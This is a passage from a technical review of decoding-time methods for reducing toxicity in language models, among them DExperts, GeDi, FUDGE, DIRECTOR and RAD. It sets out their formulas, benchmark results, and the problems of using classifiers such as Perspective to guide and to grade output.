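| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 0.35 | 52.0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small | 11.8% | 0.30 | 38.2 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium | 12.5% | 0.31 | 32.5 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large | 12.8% | 0.31 | 32.4 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

GeDi and DExperts both cut toxicity far more than further training did. DExperts lost little fluency, but GeDi more than doubled the perplexity. The size of the extra models hardly affected toxicity, and the smallest pair, at 124 million parameters each, did slightly better than the largest.

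The expert on its own wrote poor text that was not much less toxic than GPT-2's. Most of the benefit came from the comparison with the anti-expert. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, the text was still less toxic than GeDi's, though it became less fluent and more repetitive. They also trained an expert and anti-expert on very little data. With about 650 toxic comments and about three minutes of training, DExperts reached roughly GeDi's level of toxicity.

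PPLM made almost no difference here, although it had the lowest toxicity in Gehman and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues used a larger GPT-2, retrained the classifier to fit it, and tuned the step size and number of steps on 20 openings. One of these changes may have made PPLM less effective, or PPLM may be sensitive to its settings. Absolute figures from the two papers are not comparable, because Jigsaw does not announce every update to Perspective or let researchers call old versions (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). But an update can't explain why PPLM failed to improve on a baseline from the same experiment.

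Human judges also found DExperts less toxic, but the effect was smaller than on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues showed them pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from another system. The judges picked DExperts as less toxic more often than every alternative. They rated it as fluent as plain GPT-2 and preferred it on toxicity by a margin of 10 percentage points. The effect was smaller because the judges saw single continuations drawn at random, and most pairs contained nothing toxic to compare. The benchmark's toxicity probability, which fell from 52 to 13 per cent, is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. If every opening carried the same risk, those figures would correspond to about 2.9 and 0.5 per cent of single continuations.

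DExperts needs only the base model's output, so it can steer a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Liu and colleagues tried this on Ada, a version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's API, which returned the probabilities of the top 100 tokens at each step. Using DExperts to choose among those 100 tokens lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

Researchers still use the same measures. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic passages in the training text instead of steering the output, and reports a fall in toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL. DExperts achieved a larger relative reduction five years earlier, though on a different version of GPT-2 and from a different starting point. A model trained on the rewritten text runs at its normal speed, whereas DExperts took two to three times as long as the base model.

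### Why DExperts did better than GeDi

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than using them to estimate a class probability. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the two systems differed in other ways. They ran GeDi with its released scorer and recommended settings, including the exponent of 30 and a penalty on repeated words. That penalty probably accounts for some of GeDi's high perplexity, since ordinary English often repeats words. The scorers were also trained on different data. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on DExperts' training data and it did slightly worse, so the data don't explain the gap there, but they report no such check for toxicity.

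The sentiment results also suggest why detoxification suits this kind of steering. On prompts that GPT-2 nearly always continued negatively, DExperts with both an expert and an anti-expert produced positive continuations 36 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GeDi. With only an anti-expert trained on negative text, it did so 4 per cent of the time. Steering away from negative sentiment mostly produces other negative or neutral wording, but detoxification only requires the new wording to be harmless.

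The formulas also differ in that GeDi's class probability depends on the whole prefix, which changes how hard it steers. Suppose one candidate would raise D by 1 and another would lower it by 1. Ignoring the exponent and the division by length, if the prefix has D = −5 and so already looks toxic, GeDi multiplies the better candidate's probability relative to the other by 7.3. If the prefix is neutral, the factor is 2.7. If it has D = 5 and looks safe, the factor is only 1.02, because both candidates leave the class probability close to 1. DExperts with α = 1 would apply a factor of 7.4 in all three cases.

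GeDi therefore barely changes the base model's predictions while the text looks safe. This is sensible if the class probability is right, but if the scorer is overconfident, the steering is weakest just before a harmless-looking text turns toxic. The benchmark's non-toxic openings create this situation. DExperts steers at every step regardless of how safe the text looks so far, which may be part of its advantage.

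### A verdict on the text or a preference among tokens

At each step, the difference that DExperts computes compares candidates for the next token and doesn't measure how toxic the prefix is. After "You are a worthless idiot", the expert and the anti-expert may give a full stop about the same probability, so the difference for that token is close to zero even though the text is abusive. Any evidence from earlier words applies equally to all candidates, so it cancels out when the program rescales the probabilities. A halting filter that used only the latest difference would therefore miss an insult once another token had followed it.

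The sum of the differences over all tokens is another matter. It is GeDi's D, with the expert and anti-expert in place of the two labels, and it does measure the text as a whole. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved that such a running sum is also a forecast. They studied scores of the form

r = β × log(P_trained(text) / P_reference(text))

where a developer trains one language model so that r is high for good texts and low for bad ones, and β is a fixed scale. The same formula applied to a prefix gives

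running sum = β × log(average of e^(r/β) over the ways the reference model might finish the text)

So the score of a prefix follows from the scores of its possible endings, with no separate training on prefixes. It is a kind of average that favours high scores. If β is 1, and half of the endings would score 0 and the other half 2, the running sum is 1.43, between the ordinary average of 1 and the best possible score of 2. This sum is a forecast of the final score, and each token contributes the amount by which it changes the forecast. DExperts uses these contributions to choose the next token but never adds them up.

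This applies to GeDi in a simpler form. Without the division by length, its class probability equals the chance that the finished text belongs to the non-toxic class, provided that a coin toss decided which of the two labels to use and the small model wrote the text with that label. GPT-2 writes the actual text, so this condition does not hold. For DExperts, the reference model in the formula is the anti-expert, so the running sum forecasts how a text would end if a model trained on toxic comments finished it. The proof also covers only the models' own score for the finished text, which may differ from a human reader's judgement. If the two models would wrongly score a quotation in the complete text as abuse, the running sum forecasts that wrong score.

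Yuan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics. They trained it only on whole solutions marked correct or incorrect, then had it pick one of 64 solutions to a problem by scoring the steps of each. It outperformed a method that labels every step by running rollouts from it and takes about 38.8 times as much computing. Adding step labels to its training did not improve it further. For this kind of scorer, labels on whole texts can therefore be enough to produce useful scores for parts of a text. The test did not include stopping a solution midway, which would depend on the level of the score as well as the ranking.

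Two related models can also locate toxic words in finished text. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) describes a system inspired by DExperts that masks such words and fills the gaps with alternatives. Its models read the sentence on both sides of a word, so unlike a prefix scorer, they can use the words after a quoted insult when deciding whether to replace it.

The trick that made GeDi fast is less useful to a halting filter, which needs only one score per step, for the token that the base model has just written. An ordinary classifier supplies that score in one pass, where GeDi needs two. GeDi's approach may also be less accurate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared scores based on the ratio of two probabilities with scores from a small classifier layer on top of the same language model. They trained both on the same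 preferences between chatbot answers, using six models. The ratio scores usually did worse when the test answers had been paraphrased or translated, because they depended more on the exact tokens. Raising the score of one answer need not raise the score of another with the same meaning, and can even lower it.

The ratio score's weakness did not come from its language model being unable to write good answers. In a puzzle about finding a route through a network, the score told right routes from wrong ones 99.3 per cent of the time, although the model could not produce a single right one. On mathematics and programming, which were new to both kinds of scorer, the ratio scores did as well as the classifier layer or better. Razin and colleagues scored complete answers for quality, so their results bear only indirectly on toxicity in prefixes. But people reword abuse to get it past filters, and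 a score that depends on exact wording is easier to evade by rewording.

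## 2021: FUDGE predicts how the finished text will turn out

GeDi and DExperts used language models as scorers, which avoided running a classifier on every candidate token. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), which Yang and Klein presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in June 2021, returned to an ordinary classifier.

FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the desired property. Yang and Klein trained the classifier on fragments to make this prediction. Dathathri and colleagues had used the same multiplication in an unsuccessful sentiment baseline, but with a classifier trained on complete sentences.

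### Deriving the rule

Let a stand for an attribute of the finished text, such as being formal or being harmless. The base model gives P(token | prefix), the probability of each next token. Steering the text toward a requires P(token | prefix, a), the probability of that token among texts that end up with the attribute.

The chance that the base model picks a certain token and that the text then turns out to have the attribute is

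P(token and a | prefix) = P(token | prefix) × P(a | prefix + token)

Dividing by the chance that the text will have the attribute at all, given only the prefix, turns this into the wanted probability:

P(token | prefix, a) = P(token | prefix) × P(a | prefix + token) / P(a | prefix)

The divisor is the same for every candidate token, so the program can leave it out, multiply the other two factors, and rescale the products to add up to one.

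Suppose that only three tokens are possible and that the attribute is a harmless ending:

| Token | Base probability | Chance of a harmless ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Token A began as the most likely token and is now the least likely. B's probability rises more than C's because B started out more probable and has a slightly higher predicted chance of leading to a finished text with the desired attribute.

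The products add up to 0.53, which is the divisor, or normaliser, that the program left out. This total is the average of the three chances, weighted by how often the base model picks each token. It is therefore the chance of a harmless ending before any of the three has been chosen, which is the score of the prefix. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to train a scorer called NADO, which is penalised whenever its score for a prefix differs from the weighted average of its scores one token later.

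If the program steers only this one choice and the base model finishes the text unaided, the chance of a harmless ending rises from 53 to 74 per cent. If it steers every later choice as well, and the scores are exact, the chance rises to 100 per cent, because at the last token each candidate's score is either 0 or 1. The result is then the same as with rejection sampling, a simpler procedure that has the base model write many complete texts and discards the harmful ones. Rejection sampling needs no prefix scorer, but in this example it would discard 47 drafts in 100. For an attribute that the base model almost never produces by chance, it could run for days without finding a usable text.

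### Every prefix takes the label of its text

To train the classifier, Yang and Klein start from complete texts labelled for the attribute. They cut each text after its first token, after its second, and so on, and give each prefix the label of the whole text. Li and colleagues had used this final-label training in 2017 to forecast the length of a reply.

The classifier learns to forecast from labels, many of which look absurd individually. A formal letter that begins "I" contributes the example "I: formal", and a rude message that begins with the same word contributes "I: informal". If 1,000 training texts begin with "I" and 300 of them are formal, the usual training loss is lowest when the classifier gives "I" a score of 0.3, which is the right forecast when nothing else about the text is known. Most longer prefixes occur only once in the data, so the classifier has to generalise from similar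 ones.

The scorer learns how often the attribute occurs in the training texts, but the rule requires the chance that *the base model's* continuation will have it. The two match only if the endings in the training data are typical of what the base model writes. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss is then lowest at the true chance. Yang and Klein met this condition in two of their three experiments by training on 10 million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 Medium. Developers of safety filters later disagreed about whether labels based on the finished text suit a scorer that has to stop a text.

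### A small classifier and a shortlist

The classifier has to score every candidate separately, so Yang and Klein kept it small. It is a three-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text token by token and carries forward a running summary, with each layer 300 numbers wide. It must split text into the same tokens as the base model, but otherwise it needs only that model's output probabilities. A developer can therefore reuse the classifier with a larger model that has the same vocabulary. PPLM, by contrast, must compute gradients inside the base model, and OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did not offer them at the time.

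FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks as most likely. In the topic experiment described below, Yang and Klein also tried 100 and 400. The average number of on-topic words per text was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so going from 200 to 400 added little. FUDGE produced all 420 texts for that experiment in 15 minutes on one graphics card, compared with a few hours for PPLM.

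### Couplets

The first experiment used the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The program received the first line of each couplet and had to write a second line that had ten syllables in iambic metre, rhymed with the first, and ended a sentence. A rule-based checker used a pronouncing dictionary to decide whether a line met all the conditions.

Yang and Klein trained three predictors, one each for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. The rhyme and sentence-end predictors also receive the number of syllables still to come, and the rhyme predictor receives the sound to be matched. The training examples were passages of ordinary prose generated by GPT-2, which contained almost no correct couplets. Yang and Klein cut up to ten syllables off the end of each passage and trained each predictor to forecast a property of the complete passage.

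To combine the predictors, the program adds their log-probabilities to that of the base model:

score of a token = log P_base + log P(metre) + log P(rhyme) + log P(sentence end)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which is correct if the three attributes are independent once the prefix is known. Knowing that a line will rhyme should then not help predict whether it will scan. This is roughly true of rhyme and metre, so nobody has to collect training texts that have all three attributes.

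FUDGE produced an acceptable line 44 per cent of the time. GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar passages, with the desired metre, rhyme and ending given as labels at the start, did so 21 per cent of the time. Plain GPT-2 and PPLM both scored zero. FUDGE's predictors take the text itself as input, while PPLM's use GPT-2's last layer. PPLM's metre and rhyme predictors were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that the last layer does not hold this information in an accessible form.

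Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 per cent of the time, mostly because the checker was too narrow. It rejected loose rhymes such as "one" and "alone", and a fifth of his lines contain a word missing from the dictionary.

One of the successes shows what forecasting adds. The first line ended in "fear", and the program generated "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear" as the second. "Clear" could naturally have followed "That's", the seventh syllable, but the rhyme would have come two syllables too soon. Adding "pretty" put it in the right place. A scorer that rewarded rhyming words as soon as they became possible would have favoured "clear" right after "That's".

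Another attempt reached its tenth syllable in the middle of a sentence, with the line "would you still have loved that child for that? I'm". Most failures were either a missed rhyme or a sentence that didn't end on the tenth syllable.

The lines were also less fluent. Perplexity rose from 44.3 for plain GPT-2 to 70.9, and an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. The fine-tuned model also had a grammar score of 0.44, but its perplexity was 55.8. Some of the rise in perplexity is due to verse using less predictable words than prose, and Shakespeare's lines had a perplexity of 334.

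For couplets, enforcing metre and rhyme word by word would work better than forecasting them, because both can be checked from the text written so far. Yang and Klein point out that an earlier poetry program, Hafez, could have reached a perfect score this way. They still had FUDGE forecast both, so that the same method would also work for attributes that can't be checked from partial text.

### Topics

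Topic is one of those attributes. Yang and Klein paired each of seven topics, including space, politics and religion, with each of 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on". The program wrote three texts of 80 tokens for each pair. It received the topic only as a list of typical words, which for space included "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut".

The predictor for this task takes a prefix and one word from the list, and estimates whether the word will appear later in the text. Words that have already appeared do not count, because the aim was to keep the text on topic to the end. A safety filter would need to count earlier text as well, since a threat in the third sentence is still a reason to stop at the tenth.

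A text about space need not mention every word on the list. Yang and Klein therefore aimed for four of them and weighted each word's log-probability by 4 divided by the length of the list, or 4/18 for space. This is a rougher approximation than the rule for couplets. It also assumes that the words occur independently, which they admit may be imperfect. For example, a text that mentions an astronaut is more likely than most to mention an orbit.

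Yang and Klein counted related words that the program had never been given, because a program could score well on the listed words just by repeating them. They also asked human judges to compare FUDGE with each alternative in pairs. One alternative, a word-level form of weighted decoding, adds a fixed bonus to every word on the list. The table gives FUDGE's human ratings as ranges because they varied with the system it was paired with.

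| Method | Related words per text | Perplexity | On topic, human judges | Fluency out of 5, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.22 | 37.1 | 16% | 4.11 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 24.9 | 24% | 3.95 |
| Fixed word bonus | 0.14 | 33.8 | 49% | 2.50 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 43.1 | 45% | 4.05 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 40.7 | 74–78% | 4.16–4.30 |

The word bonus failed as it had for See and colleagues' chatbot. Given the topic of politics, it produced "imports" over and over. The perplexity of its text was still low, which shows that perplexity does not penalize repetition. FUDGE beat PPLM by a large margin in the human ratings, but its lead in the word counts is less certain (p = 0.04).

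Here the judges rated FUDGE's text slightly more fluent than plain GPT-2's. One of the texts about space mentions "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list, but it leads naturally to "Earth", which was. A bonus for listed words could not have made "ship" more likely. However, FUDGE did not always produce text on the topic. Given the topic of space and the opening "It has been shown", it wrote a passage about using lasers to kill cells.

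Stronger steering reduces fluency. When Yang and Klein raised the target from four words to eight, the count of related words rose from 0.59 to 0.76 and perplexity rose from 40.7 to 56.5. With a target of two words, the figures were 0.49 and 38.6.

The trade-off looks milder with a much stronger base model. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, used FUDGE to keep the Japanese of Qwen2.5-72B, a large open chatbot, simple enough for beginners. Their classifier predicts a sentence's difficulty from its beginning, and the program considers only the chatbot's 50 most likely next tokens. They take a weighted average of the two models' raw scores instead of multiplying probabilities by Bayes' rule. With 80 per cent of the weight on the classifier, perplexity rose only from 4.62 to 5.13. Above 90 per cent, fluency declined sharply. Jin and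 colleagues suspect that the short list of candidates protects the text, since it contains only plausible continuations according to the chatbot.

Six students of Japanese tried the steered chatbot. They could understand 83.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 39.4 per cent when the chatbot was only instructed to keep its language simple. In the automatic tests, the steered replies were also about a quarter shorter, which may have made them easier to understand. Jin and colleagues could not try FUDGE on GPT-4 because FUDGE requires the full list of token probabilities.

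### Formality in translation

In the third experiment, Yang and Klein steered a program that translates Spanish into English. The source texts were transcripts of casual phone conversations, full of false starts, and the aim was a more formal translation with the same meaning. They measured how well the meaning was preserved by using BLEU to compare the output with translations that people had rewritten to be more fluent. They measured formality with a separate classifier, trained on a different subject area from the classifier used for steering.

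FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96. With a translator fine-tuned on similar conversations, FUDGE raised formality by a comparable amount (0.41 to 0.48) but barely changed BLEU (22.03 to 22.18). A second program that rewrote the original translator's output in a formal style reached 0.96 for formality, but BLEU fell to 7.87 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

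The improvements are small, and many only add a capital letter or a full stop. Occasionally the steering removed a false start, changing "Ah, in my, in England, for example" to "Ah, in England, for example". The classifier never sees the Spanish, because Yang and Klein assume that formality is independent of meaning and rely on the translation model to preserve the meaning.

In this experiment, unlike the others, the classifier learned from English sentences that people had written about entertainment and music, rather than from the base model's outputs. Meng and colleagues object that the two factors in the product then describe different kinds of text, so multiplying them is no longer a correct use of Bayes' rule. They repeated the test with NADO, trained on 80,000 of the translator's outputs that a classifier had labelled as formal or informal. BLEU rose to about 21, compared with FUDGE's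 17.96, and formality rose to between 0.52 and 0.54.

The mismatch probably explains some of the difference. But NADO also takes the Spanish sentence as input, which gives strong clues to how the translation is likely to continue, and it has the extra penalty on inconsistent scores. The comparison doesn't separate these causes.

### Steering needs only relative scores

In the three-token example, suppose the scorer outputs half the true chance for every token, so its scores are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.40. The products are then 0.05, 0.135 and 0.08, which sum to 0.265. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30, the same as before. Any other positive constant would also cancel.

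The constant may even differ from one prefix to the next, as long as all candidates at the same step share it. Yang and Klein rely on this for their rhyme predictor, whose outputs are not proper probabilities. They add these outputs directly to the base model's scores, and the rescaling cancels the constant.

An error that affects only one candidate can change the ranking. If the scorer halves only B's chance, to 0.45, the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.34 and 0.41, and C overtakes B.

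The scale of the scores also matters when a program compares different prefixes. Zhao and colleagues' method writes several texts in parallel, drops the less promising ones partway through and copies the better ones. A scorer that rated one prefix too high and another too low would make the method keep the wrong texts. Even with a single text, a halting filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let the prefix in the example continue at its true score of 0.53 but stop it at the halved score of 0.265.

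Steering can work well even when the scores no longer match true probabilities. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (Laabid and Garg, 2026) applies FUDGE's rule to chemistry, where a language model writes, as a string of symbols, the ingredients from which a given molecule could be made. The paper starts from the condition for one token to overtake another. In the example, B overtakes A if B's score is more than 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times A's, and B's score is 4.5 times A's.

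Laabid and Garg argue that ordinary training on partial texts rarely produces a large enough ratio in their field. To estimate A's low score reliably, the classifier would need, for each prefix, about ten training examples that continue with A and still turn out as wanted, which collections of chemical reactions seldom contain. Laabid and Garg therefore add a training penalty that applies unless the correct token outscores the token the base model ranks highest by a fixed margin. With this scorer favouring the requested type of reaction, a search program found a complete route to 78.4 per cent of 190 target molecules, compared with 16.8 per cent without steering. The penalty makes the scorer better at ranking tokens, but it pushes scores apart even when the true probabilities are closer, which may well make the scores less suitable for a fixed threshold.

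### Why the attribute is not guaranteed

With exact scores for every token, the rule would never produce a text without the attribute, provided the base model could produce one with it. Yang and Klein say FUDGE falls short of this because its classifier only approximates the true chance, and because the program considers only 200 candidate tokens, which may not include any that could still lead to a text with the attribute.

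Small errors in the scores can also add up over many tokens. Meng and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the steered texts can stray from the ideal ones when every score is within a factor δ of the truth. In KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the limit is (2L + 2) × ln δ for a text of L tokens. If the scores also satisfy the averaging identity exactly, so that the products need no rescaling, the limit is 2 × ln δ at any length. For scores within 10 per cent of the truth and a text of 20 tokens, the limit is about 4.0 without the identity and 0.19 with it.

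The rule also has no way to stop generation. If the true chances of a harmless ending in the example were 0.002, 0.009 and 0.008, the new probabilities would still be 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30, and the program would carry on writing. Only the normaliser, now 0.0053, would show that the text was almost certain to end badly if the base model finished it. FUDGE uses that number only to rescale the products, but a halting filter could use it to decide when to stop.

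Yang and Klein ran no experiment on toxicity. They mention detoxification only in their ethics remarks, as a beneficial use of controlled generation, citing PPLM and GeDi. Their results also don't carry over directly to toxicity. For the couplets, a program could check metre and rhyme in millions of training texts by rule. No such rule exists for toxicity, so the labels have to come from human raters or from a classifier such as Perspective. A prefix scorer trained on a classifier's labels also learns to predict the classifier's mistakes.

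## 2021 to 2023: what detoxification tests showed about judging fragments

Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on toxicity, so the evidence comes from later work that used it as a baseline. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) tested it on a chatbot that tended to answer abuse with abuse, and FUDGE hardly helped. Their own system combines the scorer and the language model in one network, and a classifier judged about nine in ten of its replies to be safe.

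### One network for writing and scoring

DIRECTOR is a transformer with two output layers that share an internal representation of the prefix. One layer gives the usual probability for each possible next token. The other gives each token a separate score between 0 and 1, estimating the chance that the text is safe if that token comes next. A single pass therefore scores the whole vocabulary, without the extra model that GeDi and FUDGE need. DIRECTOR multiplies the two outputs, as GeDi does, and its best version first raises the safety score to the power of 5.

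DIRECTOR's training alternates between ordinary conversations, which train the token probabilities, and texts labelled safe or unsafe, which train the scores. The labelled texts were Wikipedia comments and two collections of chat data. Arora and colleagues gave every token the label of its whole text, so this is also final-label training. Each position in a training text has only one next token, so the scores of all other tokens at that position have no label. One version of DIRECTOR adds a penalty that pulls those scores towards 0.5.

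In the test, a chatbot called BlenderBot replied to toxic Wikipedia comments, and a separate classifier judged the replies. To check that steering did not harm ordinary conversation, Arora and colleagues also measured the word overlap between the chatbot's replies and human ones in friendly chats (F1, where higher is better).

| Method | Safe replies | Overlap with human replies | Seconds per reply |
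|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered chatbot | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.23 |
| Reranking finished replies | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.99 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 0.155 | 3.73 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| DIRECTOR with the extra penalty | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.29 |

PACER is a variant of FUDGE that scores a sample of candidate tokens and then reranks the finished replies. It did no better than reranking alone, so its prefix scores may have added nothing. Arora and colleagues discussed GeDi but did not test it.

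It is not obvious why FUDGE did so badly. In a second experiment, on replies that contradict the conversation so far, it raised the share of consistent replies from 77 to 88 per cent, about as much as reranking did. One possible cause is that Arora and colleagues let FUDGE choose among 10 candidate tokens, where Yang and Klein had used 200. After an abusive message, the chatbot's ten most likely tokens may all lead to toxic replies.

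Part of DIRECTOR's advantage comes from training the whole network on the safety labels. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the scoring layer, 77.5 per cent of replies were safe. They attributed this result to a weaker classifier. Training the shared network may also have made the language model itself less likely to produce unsafe text, which would have little to do with judging prefixes.

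DIRECTOR's replies are often conciliatory. When a message opened with an obscenity and an order to stay away, the model generated "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Arora and colleagues concede that such replies can be generic or only loosely connected to the message, but they think replying this way may be a good strategy.

DIRECTOR had better labels for repetition than for toxicity. A program can mark exactly which tokens belong to a repeated phrase, and with those labels DIRECTOR almost eliminated repeated four-token phrases. For toxicity, it had only one label for each whole text.

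### Reusing the scorer's earlier work

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, kept the scorer separate, as in FUDGE, and made it cheaper to run. Their method, RAD, uses the smallest GPT-2 as a scorer. They trained it on two million online comments from a Jigsaw competition, which people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The scorer predicts the comment's final rating after every token, and the loss for a comment of l tokens is

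loss = [1 × (r₁ − r)² + 2 × (r₂ − r)² + … + l × (r_l − r)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r is the rating of the whole comment and rₜ is the prediction after t tokens. This is final-label training in which later predictions count for more. In a 20-token comment, an error at the end costs 20 times as much as the same error on the first token, where nobody could predict much anyway.

As a side effect, the division makes a five-token opening count about 15 times as much in a 10-token comment as in a 40-token one, which biases the scorer's forecast towards the way short comments end.

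RAD's scorer saves computation by reading text from left to right. Its representation of each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the program stores that representation, reuses it as the text grows, and computes only the new token. Writing 20 tokens with 20 candidates at each step takes 400 token computations, compared with 4,200 if the scorer reread the text from the beginning every time.

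Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD needs 3.4 times the computation of GPT-2 Large alone, slightly more than DExperts (3.0) and well above GeDi (1.9). With Meta's much larger LLaMA 65B, the factor is only 1.03, because the scorer stays small. A halting filter would need to score only one candidate per step, so on the same estimates it would add about 12 per cent to the computation for GPT-2 Large and about 0.1 per cent to that for LLaMA 65B.

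The program steers by multiplying each candidate's probability by e^(β × score), where a higher score means less toxic text. With β = 100, scoring 0.05 higher than another candidate raises a candidate's relative probability by a factor of 148. The table compares RAD, choosing among 20 candidates, with earlier methods on the harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Deng and Raffel rescored all these texts with Perspective in 2023.

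| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 25.7% | 0.384 | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 24.0% | 0.376 | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9.3% | 0.270 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 5.5% | 0.242 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 2.1% | 0.201 | 32.4 |
| RAD, β = 10 | 7.6% | 0.265 | 12.5 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 1.4% | 0.183 | 13.1 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.5% | 0.148 | 13.7 |
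| RAD, β = 300 | 0.1% | 0.099 | 20.0 |

RAD reaches lower toxicity than DExperts, but its lead in fluency is doubtful. Deng and Raffel compared RAD's perplexity with figures for older steering methods that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. Unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 25.5 in the 2021 results but 11.3 in Deng and Raffel's. The drop probably comes from sampling only among the most likely tokens, which lowers perplexity with or without steering. When Deng and Raffel raised the number of candidate tokens to 50, RAD's perplexity at β = 10 rose from 12.5 to 16.9.

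Steering worked less well on LLaMA 65B, where β = 100 lowered the toxicity probability from 21.5 to 8.1 per cent. Deng and Raffel suspect that tokenization is the cause, because LLaMA splits words differently from GPT-2 and the scorer therefore receives fragments unlike those it was trained on. A halting filter that serves several language models could have the same problem.

### The grader changes

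DExperts' toxicity probability fell from 12.8 per cent in 2021 to 2.1 per cent in 2023, and GeDi's fell from 21.7 to 5.5 per cent, because Perspective had become more lenient. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* reports the same shift in the benchmark, where the number of openings scored as toxic dropped from 21,744 to 11,676 when they were rescored in 2023.

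Copying old figures into a new table can therefore make a method look worse than it is. A table in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) is poor evidence that FUDGE either raises or lowers toxicity. It gives FUDGE a higher toxicity probability than unsteered GPT-2, 37.1 per cent against 25.4 per cent, but a lower expected maximum toxicity, 0.302 against 0.385. The probabilities may not be comparable, because the table's 51.8 per cent for PPLM is the 2021 figure, while the one for GPT-2 is close to the 2023 value.

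Rescoring will soon be impossible. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after 31 December 2026.

### When the guide and the grader make the same mistakes

A steering system needs a classifier to guide it, and most tests use another classifier to grade the result. If both were trained on similar comments, they probably share some errors. If both treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a system that avoids the word gets a better grade without being any less offensive. If both miss a veiled insult, it stays in the output and doesn't lower the grade.

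RAD's scorer was trained on comments that Jigsaw had published, and Jigsaw's own Perspective graded the output. In Arora and colleagues' test, the guiding and grading classifiers were trained on the same safety data, and the same model did the reranking and the grading. Even so, reranking produced a passing reply for only 74.6 per cent of messages, presumably because none of the drafts for the rest would have passed.

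Some researchers report scores from two classifiers. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports scores from both the classifier that guides generation and Perspective. Comparing them reveals when a system satisfies only its guiding classifier, but doesn't reveal errors that both classifiers share.

Human judges provide a more independent check. Arora and colleagues had people rate replies to 150 of the toxic messages. The judges found 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe (71 per cent), compared with 54 of the unsteered chatbot's (36 per cent). The classifier had reported 90 and 61 per cent. The judges' ratings confirmed the improvement, but they were lower than the classifier's for both systems. The judges did not see FUDGE's replies, so only the classifier's scores support DIRECTOR's lead over FUDGE. Deng and Raffel relied on Perspective to measure toxicity.

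In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared human and automatic grades on a larger scale. They applied three methods to a 1.4-billion-parameter language model: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering it with PPLM, and filtering its output. For filtering, the model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter kept the first that a classifier rated almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. On harmless openings, the filter lowered the toxicity probability from 44 to 5 per cent, while PPLM lowered it to 25 per cent. Combining the methods lowered it to 1 per cent.

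At least three people rated each of 300 texts per system. Their average toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But when detoxification was strong, people judged a much smaller share of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be toxic, and most of its remaining high scores were false alarms. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay".

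The rarity of toxic text after detoxification explains some of this. Suppose a grader flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 400 of them and 95 harmless ones, so about four flags in five are correct. If detoxification leaves only 20 toxic texts, it flags 16 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The grader's error rates haven't changed, but its score now mostly reflects false alarms. A halting filter on a well-behaved chatbot has the same problem, since nearly all the text it checks is harmless.

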